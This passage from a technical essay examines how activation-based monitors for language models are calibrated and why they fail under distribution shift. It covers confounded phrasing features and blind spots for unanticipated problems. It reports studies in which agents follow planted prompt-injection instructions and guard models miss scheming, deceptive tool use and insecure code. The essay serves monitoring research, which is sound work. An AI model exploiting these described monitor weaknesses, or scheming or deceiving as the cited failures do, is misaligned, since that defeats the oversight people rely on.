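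1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 40.1%

and over twenty it is 64.2%. This is the same effect that made the maximum over tokens unreliable on long prompts. Gao points out that without independence, the rate for ten checks could be anything from 5% to 50%, so the rate per check does not determine the rate per task. Holding the whole task to 5% with ten independent checks would require a rate of about 0.5% per check.

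Gao's solution is to calibrate on whole tasks. The developer takes the highest score from each harmless task and uses those maxima to set the threshold. Ten checks within one task then count as one calibration case, which makes the requirement of 59 cases much harder to meet.

The assumption about the distribution fails when developers calibrate on convenient data. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate using 200 prompts from a curated set of instructions. On prompts from real users, MTK's false positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Sampling error alone would explain a rate of only up to about 9%. Calibrating on real-user prompts lowered the rates to between 3.2% and 5.4% but also reduced the share of attacks that MTK caught.

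### Four monitors with thresholds fixed in advance

Gao applied these rules in four settings, fixing every threshold before looking at how it performed on test data:

- Models Under Pressure asks whether an input describes a high-stakes situation.
- LASR asks whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before it has written any of its reply.
- AgentDojo asks whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B will carry out an instruction that an attacker has planted in a tool result.
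- ST-WebAgentBench asks whether a browser agent will fail its task.

In each setting, one monitor used the visible text, one used activations and a joint monitor used both. The text monitors used word statistics and, in every setting but the first, forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter LLM. The table gives results for the three settings where a threshold was possible. The activation monitors for AgentDojo used either the last token's activations or the mean over the whole request.

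| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Caught at 5% setting | Actual false alarms | Caught at 10% setting | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, text | 0.940 | 37.8% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 5.0% |
| Models Under Pressure, joint | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| LASR, text | 0.899 | 61.3% | 4.7% | 74.1% | 11.8% |
| LASR, joint | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
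| AgentDojo, last token | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, mean activation | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |

Activations helped in the first two settings. At the 5% setting, the joint monitor's detection rate was 26 percentage points higher than the text monitor's for high-stakes inputs and 11 points higher for refusals. Neither joint monitor reached the 80% detection rate that Gao had required at both settings, but Gao chose that figure for the project, and another operator might accept less.

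In Models Under Pressure, the monitor caught 64.2% of high-stakes inputs with false alarms on 0.7% of the others. This understates how many it could detect, because the calibration set contained only 69 harmless inputs and the 5% threshold had to be set at their highest score. A larger calibration set would have allowed a looser threshold. Calibration explains less of the shortfall in LASR, where choosing the threshold without a safety margin raised the activation monitor's detection rate only from 71.9% to 74.8% at the 5% setting.

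The gap between ranking and alarm performance is largest on AgentDojo. Gao ran every case ten times and treated the ten attempts as one unit, as if an operator's system might retry a task. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged at least one safe attempt and as a detection if it flagged at least one unsafe attempt, so a case with both kinds of attempt could count towards both rates. The mean-activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 for ranking individual attempts. But at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, because no unsafe attempt scored above the threshold set by the highest-scoring safe attempts.

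The 10% thresholds failed in the opposite way. The text, last-token and joint monitors raised false alarms in 15, 14 and 15 of 75 cases (18.7% to 20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the last-token monitor would have had only a 0.17% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms. The threshold's certificate was valid for the calibration tasks but did not cover the test tasks, which were different.

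In ST-WebAgentBench, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but calibration had only 23 independent harmless task templates, and the formula requires 29 even for a 10% budget. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold and never raised an alarm. Gao does not count the absence of false alarms as a success.

These tests are small. AgentDojo had 38 positive cases, although the plan required at least 40, and catching none of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. The AgentDojo study covers one kind of attack, one model and one layer, and every detection at the 5% setting occurred in its simulated Slack workspace. The tests on Models Under Pressure and LASR were retrospective, because earlier results on both were known. In LASR, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, though leaving them out hardly changed the results.

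The use of ten attempts per case also matters. With only the first attempt of each case and new thresholds, the text monitor caught 35.7% at the 5% setting instead of 5.3%, and the joint monitor caught 14.3% instead of 2.6%. This comparison had only 14 positive cases. Gao did not select the four settings at random and does not estimate how often activation monitors fail.

### Training for the errors that matter

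If the operator knows the budget, the developer could train for it using partial AUROC. AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless cases, while partial AUROC keeps only the pairs that matter within a chosen range of false positive rates. For a range of 0% to 10%, these are the pairs whose harmless case is among the highest-scoring 10% of harmless cases.

Gao found that training the activation probe on partial AUROC lowered its full AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 on the refusal data from LASR. At the 10% setting, however, it raised detection from 77.8% to 81.1% and reduced the actual false alarm rate from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer choosing between the two probes by full AUROC would therefore have picked the one that performed worse at that setting.

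The same approach failed at the stricter setting: a version trained for the 5% range caught 57.4% of refusals, down from 71.9%, possibly because a narrower range leaves fewer harmless cases to learn from and the probe overfits to them. The success at 10% is only suggestive, because Gao had inspected the test results before trying the new objective.

Another option is to add many more harmless examples, since the threshold depends on the highest-scoring harmless cases. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam detectors with 1 to 10 positive examples and compared using 1,750 negative examples with using a balanced set. On emails like those in training, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 and detection at 1% false positives by 9.3 percentage points. On text messages, the changes were small and again had opposite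 signs, with AUROC rising by 0.012 and detection falling by 3.1 points.

A more cautious approach is to train with an ordinary objective and use the budget only to choose among the finished probes. Kramár and colleagues did roughly this for Gemini, training with cross-entropy and using their weighted error only to choose thresholds and starting points.

Choosing this way requires enough harmful test cases. If a monitor catches 20 of 40 harmful cases, its true detection rate could be from about 34% to 66%, so small differences between probes are mostly noise. Testing every candidate on the same cases helps, because the developer can then compare two candidates using only the cases where they disagree. If one catches six harmful cases that the other misses, and misses none that the other catches, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time.

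## Whether a summary still works on new data

Every comparison so far, whether in bits, AUROC or missed cases, assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the monitor will run on. This matters because I(Y; T) depends on the joint distribution of activations and labels as well as on the summary. The same function T can keep nearly all the information about Y under one distribution and none under another. Several probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts failed on long ones because of such a distribution shift.

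### Changes in the base rate and changes within a class

Write P for the distribution the developer trains on and Q for the one in use. Each has two parts, the base rate and the distribution of activations within each class:

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y)

As explained earlier, a summary T that was sufficient in training stays sufficient if only the base rate changes. The odds of harm in use are then

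Q(Y = 1 | x) / Q(Y = 0 | x) = [ P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0) ] × [ Q(Y = 1) / Q(Y = 0) ]

The first bracket depends on x only through T, and the second is a constant.

The probabilities do need correcting when the base rate changes. A score that meant a 90% chance of harm in a balanced training set corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a chance of about 0.9%. Among summaries that are not sufficient, the most informative one can also change with the base rate, as in Hoffmann and Onnela's example with two priors.

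Now let the activations within each class change too, and write

w(x, y) = Q(x | y) / P(x | y)

The odds above then have an extra factor, w(x, 1) / w(x, 0), and T stays sufficient only if this factor also depends on x through T alone. This holds, for example, under covariate shift, where the mix of conversations changes but the probability of harm given each activation pattern does not, because the factor is then constant. The guarantee does not extend to patterns that never occurred in training.

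The factor generally makes a sufficient summary insufficient. Suppose the activations contain two features, c and f, each equal to +1 or −1. In a balanced training set, each is +1 for 90% of harmful requests and −1 for 90% of harmless ones, independently within each class. The sum c + f is sufficient because it merges only the patterns (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), and a request with either pattern has a 50% chance of being harmful. The sum therefore keeps all 0.74 bits of information that the two features carry about the label.

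In use, c works as before, but f becomes random, with a 50% chance of each value. The activations now hold 0.53 bits of information, all from c. The sum keeps only 0.27 bits because it merges patterns whose chances are now 90% and 10%. Moving the threshold or refitting the probabilities cannot recover the lost information.

### When the most informative summary reads the wrong feature

A confounded summary measures something that accompanies the property in the training data but not in use. Suppose c reflects what a request asks for and f reflects how it is phrased. The developer took the harmful examples from a list of blunt commands and the harmless ones from ordinary chats, so f matches the label 98% of the time, while c still matches it 90% of the time. Choosing by information therefore favours f. In use, however, people phrase harmful and harmless requests alike, so f again matches the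 label only half the time.

| Summary | Bits, training | AUROC, training | Bits, in use | AUROC, in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c (content) | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| f (phrasing) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Trained score using both | 0.91 | 0.996 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

A developer who chooses the more informative of the two features will pick f, and the monitor will do no better than chance on new data. Testing on held-out examples from the same two sources would not reveal the problem, because f matches their labels too.

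The score trained on both features fails less severely. It gives f about 1.8 times the weight of c, so its classifications at a 50% threshold depend only on f. But its four possible values still identify both features, so it retains all 0.53 bits of information that remain. With fresh labels, the developer could reorder those values and reach an AUROC of 0.90.

### Evidence from real probes

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful questions from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench.

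A badly placed threshold does not fully explain the low detection rates here, although it can cause low rates even when the ranking is good. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of the harmless instructions in Dolly, another new dataset. One probe on Gemma-3-27B-IT flagged 16.5% of the harmful requests and 20.8% of the harmless instructions.

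The researchers tested what the probes had learned by having an LLM replace the harmful content of each request and keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. Rewording the harmless versions of HarmBench and AdvBench reduced the false alarm rate to between 0% and 17%, so the probes had relied heavily on phrasing.

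Wang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets. Those datasets are therefore easy to separate by wording, but this result doesn't show that the probes used the same words.

In many collections of test data, a prompt's source gives away its label. Of the 17 datasets that *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses for evaluation, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can classify every prompt in those eleven correctly just by recognising the source. The paper therefore trains on all datasets but one and tests on the one left out. This tests a monitor much better than a random split does, because the probe cannot have learned the quirks of the test source.

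When a summary fails on new data, the activations may still contain the information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one kind of task often failed on another, but linear probes could still do well when trained and tested on the same dataset. The activations still contained the information, but its relationship to them had changed, as with the trained score in the example. The change was largest for long answers.

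*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that asking the model to classify its input made probes rank prompts better on new datasets, even when the category names were meaningless. The paper does not claim that its probes detect harmfulness itself.

Probes also keep working after some changes in the data. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe for detecting when a model mixes up which items in its prompt belong together. Without retraining, the probe still did better than the model's own confidence on all six models when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed, and on five of the six when two of these changed at once.

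### How much variety the training data needs

If probes fail because the training data leave out some kinds of conversation, adding more examples of the kinds already included will not help much. Checkervarty's October 2026 study of synthetic training data supports this. As noted earlier, a smaller training set lowered the AUROC of instruction-following probes by up to 0.21 but hardly lowered it for probes that detect high-stakes situations and harmful replies.

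Within a single kind of conversation, instruction following is no harder to learn than the other two properties. For all three, a probe typically needed only 7 to 11 examples of that kind to get half of its eventual improvement on it. With mixed training data, the median was 164 examples for instruction following and 22 for the other two.

Probes trained on one kind of generated conversation worked better on other generated kinds than on real conversations. AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.87 for high-stakes situations, from 0.86 to 0.75 for harmful replies, and from 0.80 to 0.59 for instruction following.

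Checkervarty turns this into a rough budget. If there are K kinds of conversation, and A is the AUROC when a probe trained on one kind is tested on the others, a mixed set needs about

1 + 2 × (K − 1) × (1 − A)

times as many examples as a set of a single kind. With perfect transfer this is 1, and with none (A = 0.5) it is K. For six kinds and an A of 0.59, it is about 5. On real data, the estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of 14 test sets.

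Most of these test sets also control for topic. They pair replies to the same user message, one with the property and one without, so a probe that detects only the topic has an AUROC of 0.5.

Training the probe on real conversations of the right kind brought AUROC to between 0.99 and 1.00 on every test set. With generated conversations of the same kind, AUROC levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96 as more examples were added. The generated conversations evidently differed from the real ones in ways that affected the probe's performance.

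### Changes that have nothing to do with meaning

Activations can also change when the text stays the same. A chip that processes several requests at once may add numbers in a different order depending on the number of requests, which affects rounding. Lower numerical precision makes the rounding coarser. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (September 2026), Khatri trained 768 probes on three models under one configuration and tested them under others.

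The probes were stable overall. On activations from the end of the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual predictions changed. On activations from the 20th generated token, accuracy changed by 0.31 points on average, but 2.76% of predictions changed. The change in accuracy understated the share of predictions that changed by a factor of two at the end of the prompt and nine at the 20th token.

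At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts switched from negative to positive and 6,813 switched the other way, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Mutual information would not show such changes either, because it depends on how often scores and labels occur together, not on which cases get which score.

Most of the changed verdicts came from changes in the generated text. A tiny rounding difference can make the model choose a different token, and all the text after it may then differ. At the 20th token, verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged and 0.15% of cases where it apparently had not.

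These results are reassuring for probes that read prompts, but detecting spam and classifying the sentiment of film reviews are easy tasks. Khatri notes that safety probes with strict thresholds on harder data may be more sensitive. An operator can check by running the same conversations under both configurations and counting the verdicts that differ.

### Summaries learned from a wrong simulator

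Scientists who use approximate Bayesian computation and related methods have a similar problem, because they learn a summary from simulated data and apply it to real observations, although the simulator is never exactly right. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that a low error on held-out simulations only confirms good performance on data from that simulator. Likewise, testing a probe on the same kind of synthetic conversations it was trained on only confirms that it works on conversations of that kind.

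Whether the simulator's errors matter depends on the summary. Huang, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification*, give the example of fitting a Gaussian to skewed data. No Gaussian can reproduce the skewness, so a summary that includes it puts the real data outside anything in the simulations. A summary made of the mean and variance avoids this problem. They therefore train the summary to minimise

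usual loss + λ × distance between the simulated and observed summaries

When λ is zero, the summary keeps as much information as possible. Intermediate values give up some information for stability. If λ is very large, the summary becomes the same for every dataset, so the posterior returns to the prior.

They tested this on a model of population growth and a model of a random process, replacing 10% or 20% of the observations with data from different parameter values. Their summaries gave more accurate estimates than the usual ones when data was replaced, and were about equally accurate when it wasn't. On real radio measurements, the mismatch between the fitted model's predictions and the data fell from 0.11 to 0.03.

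The method needs the observed data during training, so it must be retrained for each new dataset. Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, keep the trained network fixed and adjust the summary of the new data instead. When a check detects a mismatch, they look for the summary whose typical data most resemble the observations. Their approach works well when some observations are outliers, but it needs many observations from one source, whereas a monitor has to judge each conversation separately.

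Kelly and colleagues also note that losing information about irrelevant features can make inference more robust. In the earlier example, dropping f lowers the information in training from 0.91 to 0.53 bits but raises the AUROC in use from 0.70 to 0.90.

A mismatch penalty would not have led to that improvement. The phrasing feature f is +1 in half of all conversations both in training and in use, so its distribution looks unchanged and the penalty is zero. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) describes the same failure with a pendulum whose swings shrink over time. If the simulator leaves out the damping, the real data look like a simulated pendulum with smaller swings, and nobody can tell from unlabelled observations that anything is wrong.

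Keeping more numbers makes such changes easier to notice. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) describes a trade-off in which richer summaries give tighter estimates and are more likely to expose a wrong simulator, but are less robust to its errors. In the monitoring example, c and f agree in 88% of training conversations but in only 50% of those in use. An operator who records both would notice the change but would need labels to learn which feature had stopped working.

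Researchers have tried to make the activations themselves more stable. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its relation to a fixed set of reference examples. This raised AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75 for probes trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another, but made almost no difference on average for probes that imitate a safety classifier.

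Activations may also change in response to monitoring itself.

### Whether the model has to use the feature

A network can compute something that its later layers ignore. Whether they use it doesn't change I(Y; T) and doesn't matter for prediction. A falling barometer, for example, predicts rain without causing it.

A summary should be more stable on new data if it measures features the model uses. If a behaviour depends on a feature, the link between them should hold for as long as the model works the same way, whereas a feature that merely accompanies the behaviour may stop doing so when the data change.

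Researchers have long known that a probe can detect a property the model does not use. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks, in which each word gets a random label. A probe that also does well on those labels may be memorising words, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the model. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from a model's representations by repeatedly training a linear probe and deleting the direction it used. Researchers can then check whether the model's behaviour changes.

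But the deleted direction may not be the right one. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe is likely to rely partly on other features even when the property's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. *Probing the Probes* (2025) showed that probes can reach high accuracy while relying entirely on spurious correlations. Some of its probes for objects in images responded to the upper corners, probably because those usually show sky.

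A more direct test copies part of the activations from one input into another and checks whether the output changes accordingly. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used such tests to find features that affect an LLM's answers, then predicted whether the answers were correct. Many features predicted correctness on familiar inputs, but few still did when the inputs changed, and those were mostly the ones the model used. A method based on the copying test itself did best in 8 of 10 changed conditions.

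In one task, the model had to identify from a sentence which of two people received something. An ordinary probe on the last prompt token had an AUROC of 0.82, which fell to 0.61 when the names came from another language and 0.44 when the sentences were reworded. The same kind of probe on features the model used had an AUROC of 0.91, which fell to 0.81 and 0.67 respectively. On two of the five tasks, however, the choice of features made almost no difference.

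In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (November 2026) applied the idea to LLMs that judge whether a program is correct. They trained probes to predict whether the LLM's verdict was right, comparing a probe on one layer's full vector with a probe on six numbers that controlled the verdict. They changed the programming language between training and testing. The table gives average AUROCs.

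| Model | Full vector, same language | Full vector, new language | Six numbers, same language | Six numbers, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The six numbers helped on Qwen3-Coder but not on gpt-oss. Using fewer numbers doesn't fully explain the gain on Qwen3-Coder, since random sets of six did much worse. When Campos and colleagues trained probes for Qwen3-Coder on one collection of programming problems, LiveCodeBench, and tested them on another, BigCodeBench, the six-number and full-vector probes both scored slightly below chance. When they trained on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench, the six numbers reached 0.70 and the full vector 0.52.

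Numbers can control the model's verdict without indicating whether the verdict is right. In three of gpt-oss's later layers, swapping the six numbers between two inputs produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time. But a probe on those numbers had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58 when the programming language changed.

The stability argument also applies mainly to properties of the model's own behaviour. Whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack is a property of the request, and the model may answer without using that distinction. A monitor for such requests may have to rely on a feature the model does not use, and the developer can check its stability only by testing it on data from sources left out of training.

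## Summaries for problems nobody has named in advance

A summary can keep working on new data and still contain no information about a problem the developer did not anticipate. Suppose the activations hold two independent features, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The first determines whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack, and the second whether the model's reply is deceptive. A summary that keeps only the first feature has the full bit of information about cyberattacks and none about deception.

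A summary that keeps both features is sufficient for cyberattacks, but a minimal sufficient summary must discard the second. It merges all activation patterns that imply the same chance of a cyberattack, so it merges deceptive replies with honest ones. The more closely a probe's score approximates that summary, the less information it can contain about anything unrelated to cyberattacks. If deception usually accompanied cyberattacks, the first feature would also give some information about deception, but only while that link lasted.

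### Two models and one sum

Statisticians found a less obvious version of this problem when they used ABC to choose between models. *Lack of confidence in ABC model choice* (Robert, Cornuet and colleagues, 2011) discusses counts that may come from either a Poisson or a geometric distribution. A Poisson distribution describes the number of independent events in a fixed period, and a geometric distribution describes the number of tails before the first head.

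Take two counts, y₁ and y₂, with sum S. Under a Poisson model with mean λ, their probability is

e^(−2λ) λ^S / (y₁! y₂!)

and under a geometric model with probability p of heads, it is

p² (1 − p)^S

By the factorisation criterion, S is sufficient for λ in the first model and for p in the second. But the two models imply different things about how a given sum divides between the counts. Given S, the Poisson model gives a pair the probability S! / (y₁! y₂! 2^S), while the geometric model makes all S + 1 pairs equally likely. For a sum of 4:

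| Pair | Probability given the sum, Poisson | Probability given the sum, geometric | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| (3, 1) | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| (2, 2) | 0.375 | 0.2 | 1.88 |

The pairs (0, 4) and (1, 3) have the same probabilities as (4, 0) and (3, 1). Given both counts, we update the odds of the Poisson model by multiplying them by the ratio in the last column. The sum alone doesn't determine this ratio, so if we have only the sum, we have to treat (4, 0) and (2, 2) as equally good evidence.

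More data does not fix this. Robert and colleagues gave λ an exponential prior with mean 1 and p a uniform prior. If the counts average 1 in the long run, the sum alone gives odds that settle at about 1.47 to 1 in favour of the Poisson model, even if the counts are geometric. Comparing the models on the individual counts would eventually identify the right one.

Didelot and colleagues had already proposed fixing this by recording the product of the factorials, y₁! y₂!, along with the sum. The product is 24 for (4, 0) and 4 for (2, 2), and the sum and product together are sufficient across both models. Robert and colleagues accept the mathematics but object that nobody knows how to find such an extra statistic for most realistic models.

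They also measured the effect of losing information in population genetics. They simulated sets of 100 genetic samples from two possible histories of three populations, then compared the history ABC chose with the one chosen using a close approximation to the full likelihood. In a simple case, the two methods hardly ever disagreed when ABC used 24 summaries, but they disagreed on 12% of samples when it used 15. In a more complex case, they disagreed on 26% even with 24 summaries. With many more genes and individuals per sample, ABC chose the right history every time, so a summary that loses information can still be good enough with enough data.

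Later work softened the criticism. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* treats model choice as inference about a discrete label and concludes that researchers can find informative summaries for it. With those summaries, they can trust ABC's choice of model about as much as its parameter estimates. *Likelihood-free Model Choice* (2015) still warns against using the method blindly.

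The later work's claim holds for models that someone can simulate. For two named models, the probability of one of them given the data is a single-number sufficient statistic, just as r(X) is for a yes/no property. But learning to estimate that probability requires examples from both models, and there are no examples of a problem nobody anticipated.

### Distance from normal activity

Without examples of the problem, a developer can still describe normal activity and measure how far each new case lies from it. The usual description is the mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ of activations on ordinary inputs, which are sufficient for a Gaussian's parameters. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new activation x is then

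d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

For two numbers x₁ and x₂ with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, this becomes

d² = (x₁² − 2ρ x₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose ρ is 0.9, so the two numbers usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.8 from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. If the activations are Gaussian, about 12% of normal cases are at least as unusual as (2, 2), and practically none are as unusual as (2, −2). *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* uses a simplified version that ignores correlations, so both points get a distance of 2.8.

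The distance can also be small for an abnormal case. Suppose ordinary values form two clusters, around −5 and +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their overall mean is 0, so a value of 0 has a distance of zero, although only about 3 in 100,000 ordinary values lie within 1 of it. A Gaussian mixture, which fits several bell curves instead of one, corrects this, but the correction seems to matter little for LLM activations. Across the five larger models that Chen and colleagues used to compare detectors of unsafe text, the mixture had an average AUROC of 0.903 and the single Gaussian 0.893.

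Any method that measures distance from ordinary data will give a small distance to a harmful input that resembles ordinary ones in every measured number. Collecting more ordinary data does not help. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how far their detector's decisions on safe inputs can differ from those it would make with unlimited safe data. They point out that separating safe from unsafe inputs also depends on where the unsafe ones lie, which cannot be learned from safe data.

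### Other summaries that need no labels

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most, and a developer keeps the first few. The reconstruction error is the squared length of the part of an activation that those directions leave out.

Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Keeping only the first direction retains 99.99% of the variance. If a misbehaving model shifts the second by 1, or ten standard deviations, the kept component does not change, but the squared reconstruction error rises from an average of 0.01 to 1.01. A monitor that tracks the error would therefore detect the shift. But a shift of 50 in the first direction leaves the error unchanged, so the monitor needs to track the kept component too. Tracking both may still not be enough if the developer drops many directions. With 1,000 directions like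 the second one, the error averages 10 and has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the same shift of 1 in one of them raises the error by only about two standard deviations. Full Mahalanobis distance does no better in this case, because all 1,000 directions have the same variance and dividing by it only rescales the sum. It has an advantage when the dropped directions differ in variance, because dividing by each direction's variance prevents high-variance directions from hiding a shift in a low-variance one.

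A histogram can summarize a neuron's values without assuming that they follow a bell curve. In *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, Akumu, Cintas and colleagues (2023) build one for each neuron from its values on known inputs, with about ten bins. For a new value, they calculate what share of the known values are at least as high. They can only give this share as a range, because the histogram does not record where values lie within a bin. If 10 of 1,000 known values are in higher bins and 20 are in the same bin, the share is between about 1% and 3%. They then search for the group of neurons whose shares are jointly the most unusual.

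For a layer of 32,768 neurons and 500 known inputs, the histograms used 570 MB of memory, while keeping the known values used 834 MB. Detection was about as good on the three tasks Akumu and colleagues tried, none of which involved a language model. The histograms do not grow with the number of known inputs, so they should save more memory when there are more inputs.

A histogram for each neuron contains no information about how neurons vary together. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the point (2, −2) is alarming because the two values have opposite signs, though each value alone is only mildly unusual. Searching over groups of neurons does not recover the correlation, because it uses only the separate shares.

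### Comparing batches instead of cases

Another approach asks whether a whole batch of recent cases differs from the training data. A two-sample test compares the distribution of some summary in the two sets. For a single number, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the shares of cases at or below each value z:

Z = max over z of | F_training(z) − F_recent(z) |

If the summary has K numbers, the developer can test each one separately and divide the accepted chance of a false alarm by K.

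In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared summaries for this purpose on handwritten digits and small photographs. They made changes such as adding noise, rotating images and removing examples of one class, then counted how often the tests detected a difference at a 5% significance level.

| Summary | 100 recent images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw pixels) | 36% | 54% | 72% |
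| 32 principal components | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Trained autoencoder | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| A classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |

The best summary was the output of a classifier already trained for another purpose, recognising what the images show. An operator who logs probe scores could run the same test on them with little extra work, which is encouraging for monitoring. But these changes mostly affected the images in ways that also disturbed the classifier. In the example with two independent features, a wave of deceptive replies would not change the distribution of cyberattack scores.

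Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that any compression maps many inputs to the same output, so someone can always construct a change that leaves the summary unchanged. They guess that such changes are very rare unless an adversary is looking for them. They do not offer the method as a defence against attacks, though monitors often face adversaries.

Batch tests also detect common changes better than rare ones. With 100 recent images, the best method detected 64% of changes that affected every image and 25% of those that affected one in ten. A problem in one conversation out of 1,000 would be much harder to detect. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for individual outliers when few cases are affected. A detected difference may also be harmless. Their tests flagged the digit collection's standard split into training and test sets because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to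 the right.

### Results on language models

Detectors that work without labels have had mixed results on LLM activations. Johnston and colleagues trained models to follow a faulty rule when certain names appeared in the prompt, then tested many kinds of detector on them. The detectors' average AUROC on addition was 0.93 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.86 for Mistral 7B. It fell to 0.53 and 0.49 on judging sentiment, although both models had learned the faulty rule. Both tasks were simple, so how hard a task looks to a person is a poor guide to whether a detector will work.

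Switching to another detector rarely helped. Across datasets and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of a method based on how isolated a case is from its neighbours, and at 0.99 with that of a simple count of sparse autoencoder features that had never been active on trusted examples. Running several of these detectors together would therefore add little. Detectors based on estimates of how the answer would change if part of the activations changed were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but a simple combination of the two types did not improve the results.

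Johnston and colleagues also found that detection was usually easier when the dataset had only one name for each behaviour, probably because the detectors were responding to an unfamiliar name. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more general criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that being far away in a network's features is not the same as coming from a different distribution, and that this mismatch causes errors which larger models and more data do not remove.

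A distance may still be useful next to a monitor trained with labels. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained a guard model, an LLM that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, and left seven kinds of failure out of its training data. They then fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's last-token activations on safe conversations and combined the two:

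combined score = guard score + λ × distance

Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. The table shows the share of failures caught with Gemma 2 9B as the guard, at a 1% false positive rate on familiar safe conversations. The last row averages only these seven kinds of failure. Their reported averages, 38.8% and 44.8%, also include familiar unsafe conversations.

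| Failure left out of training | Guard alone | Guard and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 38.1% |

The distance helped with every kind of failure, but the combined monitor still missed more than 90% of the failures involving tools or insecure code. Adding a second generic signal, how poorly an LLM trained on safe conversations predicts the text, raised the average detection rate only to 39.2%. The gain is still useful for a small model, because a 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both signals caught 29.9% of failures on average, slightly more than the 28.5% caught by a 32-billion-parameter guard of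 the same family with neither.

Feng and colleagues looked at the activations of their largest Qwen guard to see why the benefit varied. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. The distance helped most with failures far from that line, and less with flattery and attempts at control, which lay along it. They suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training data. Training a guard for known harms may therefore remove information about other problems before anyone computes a summary. Even so, the distance worked better on the guard's activations than on the original model's.

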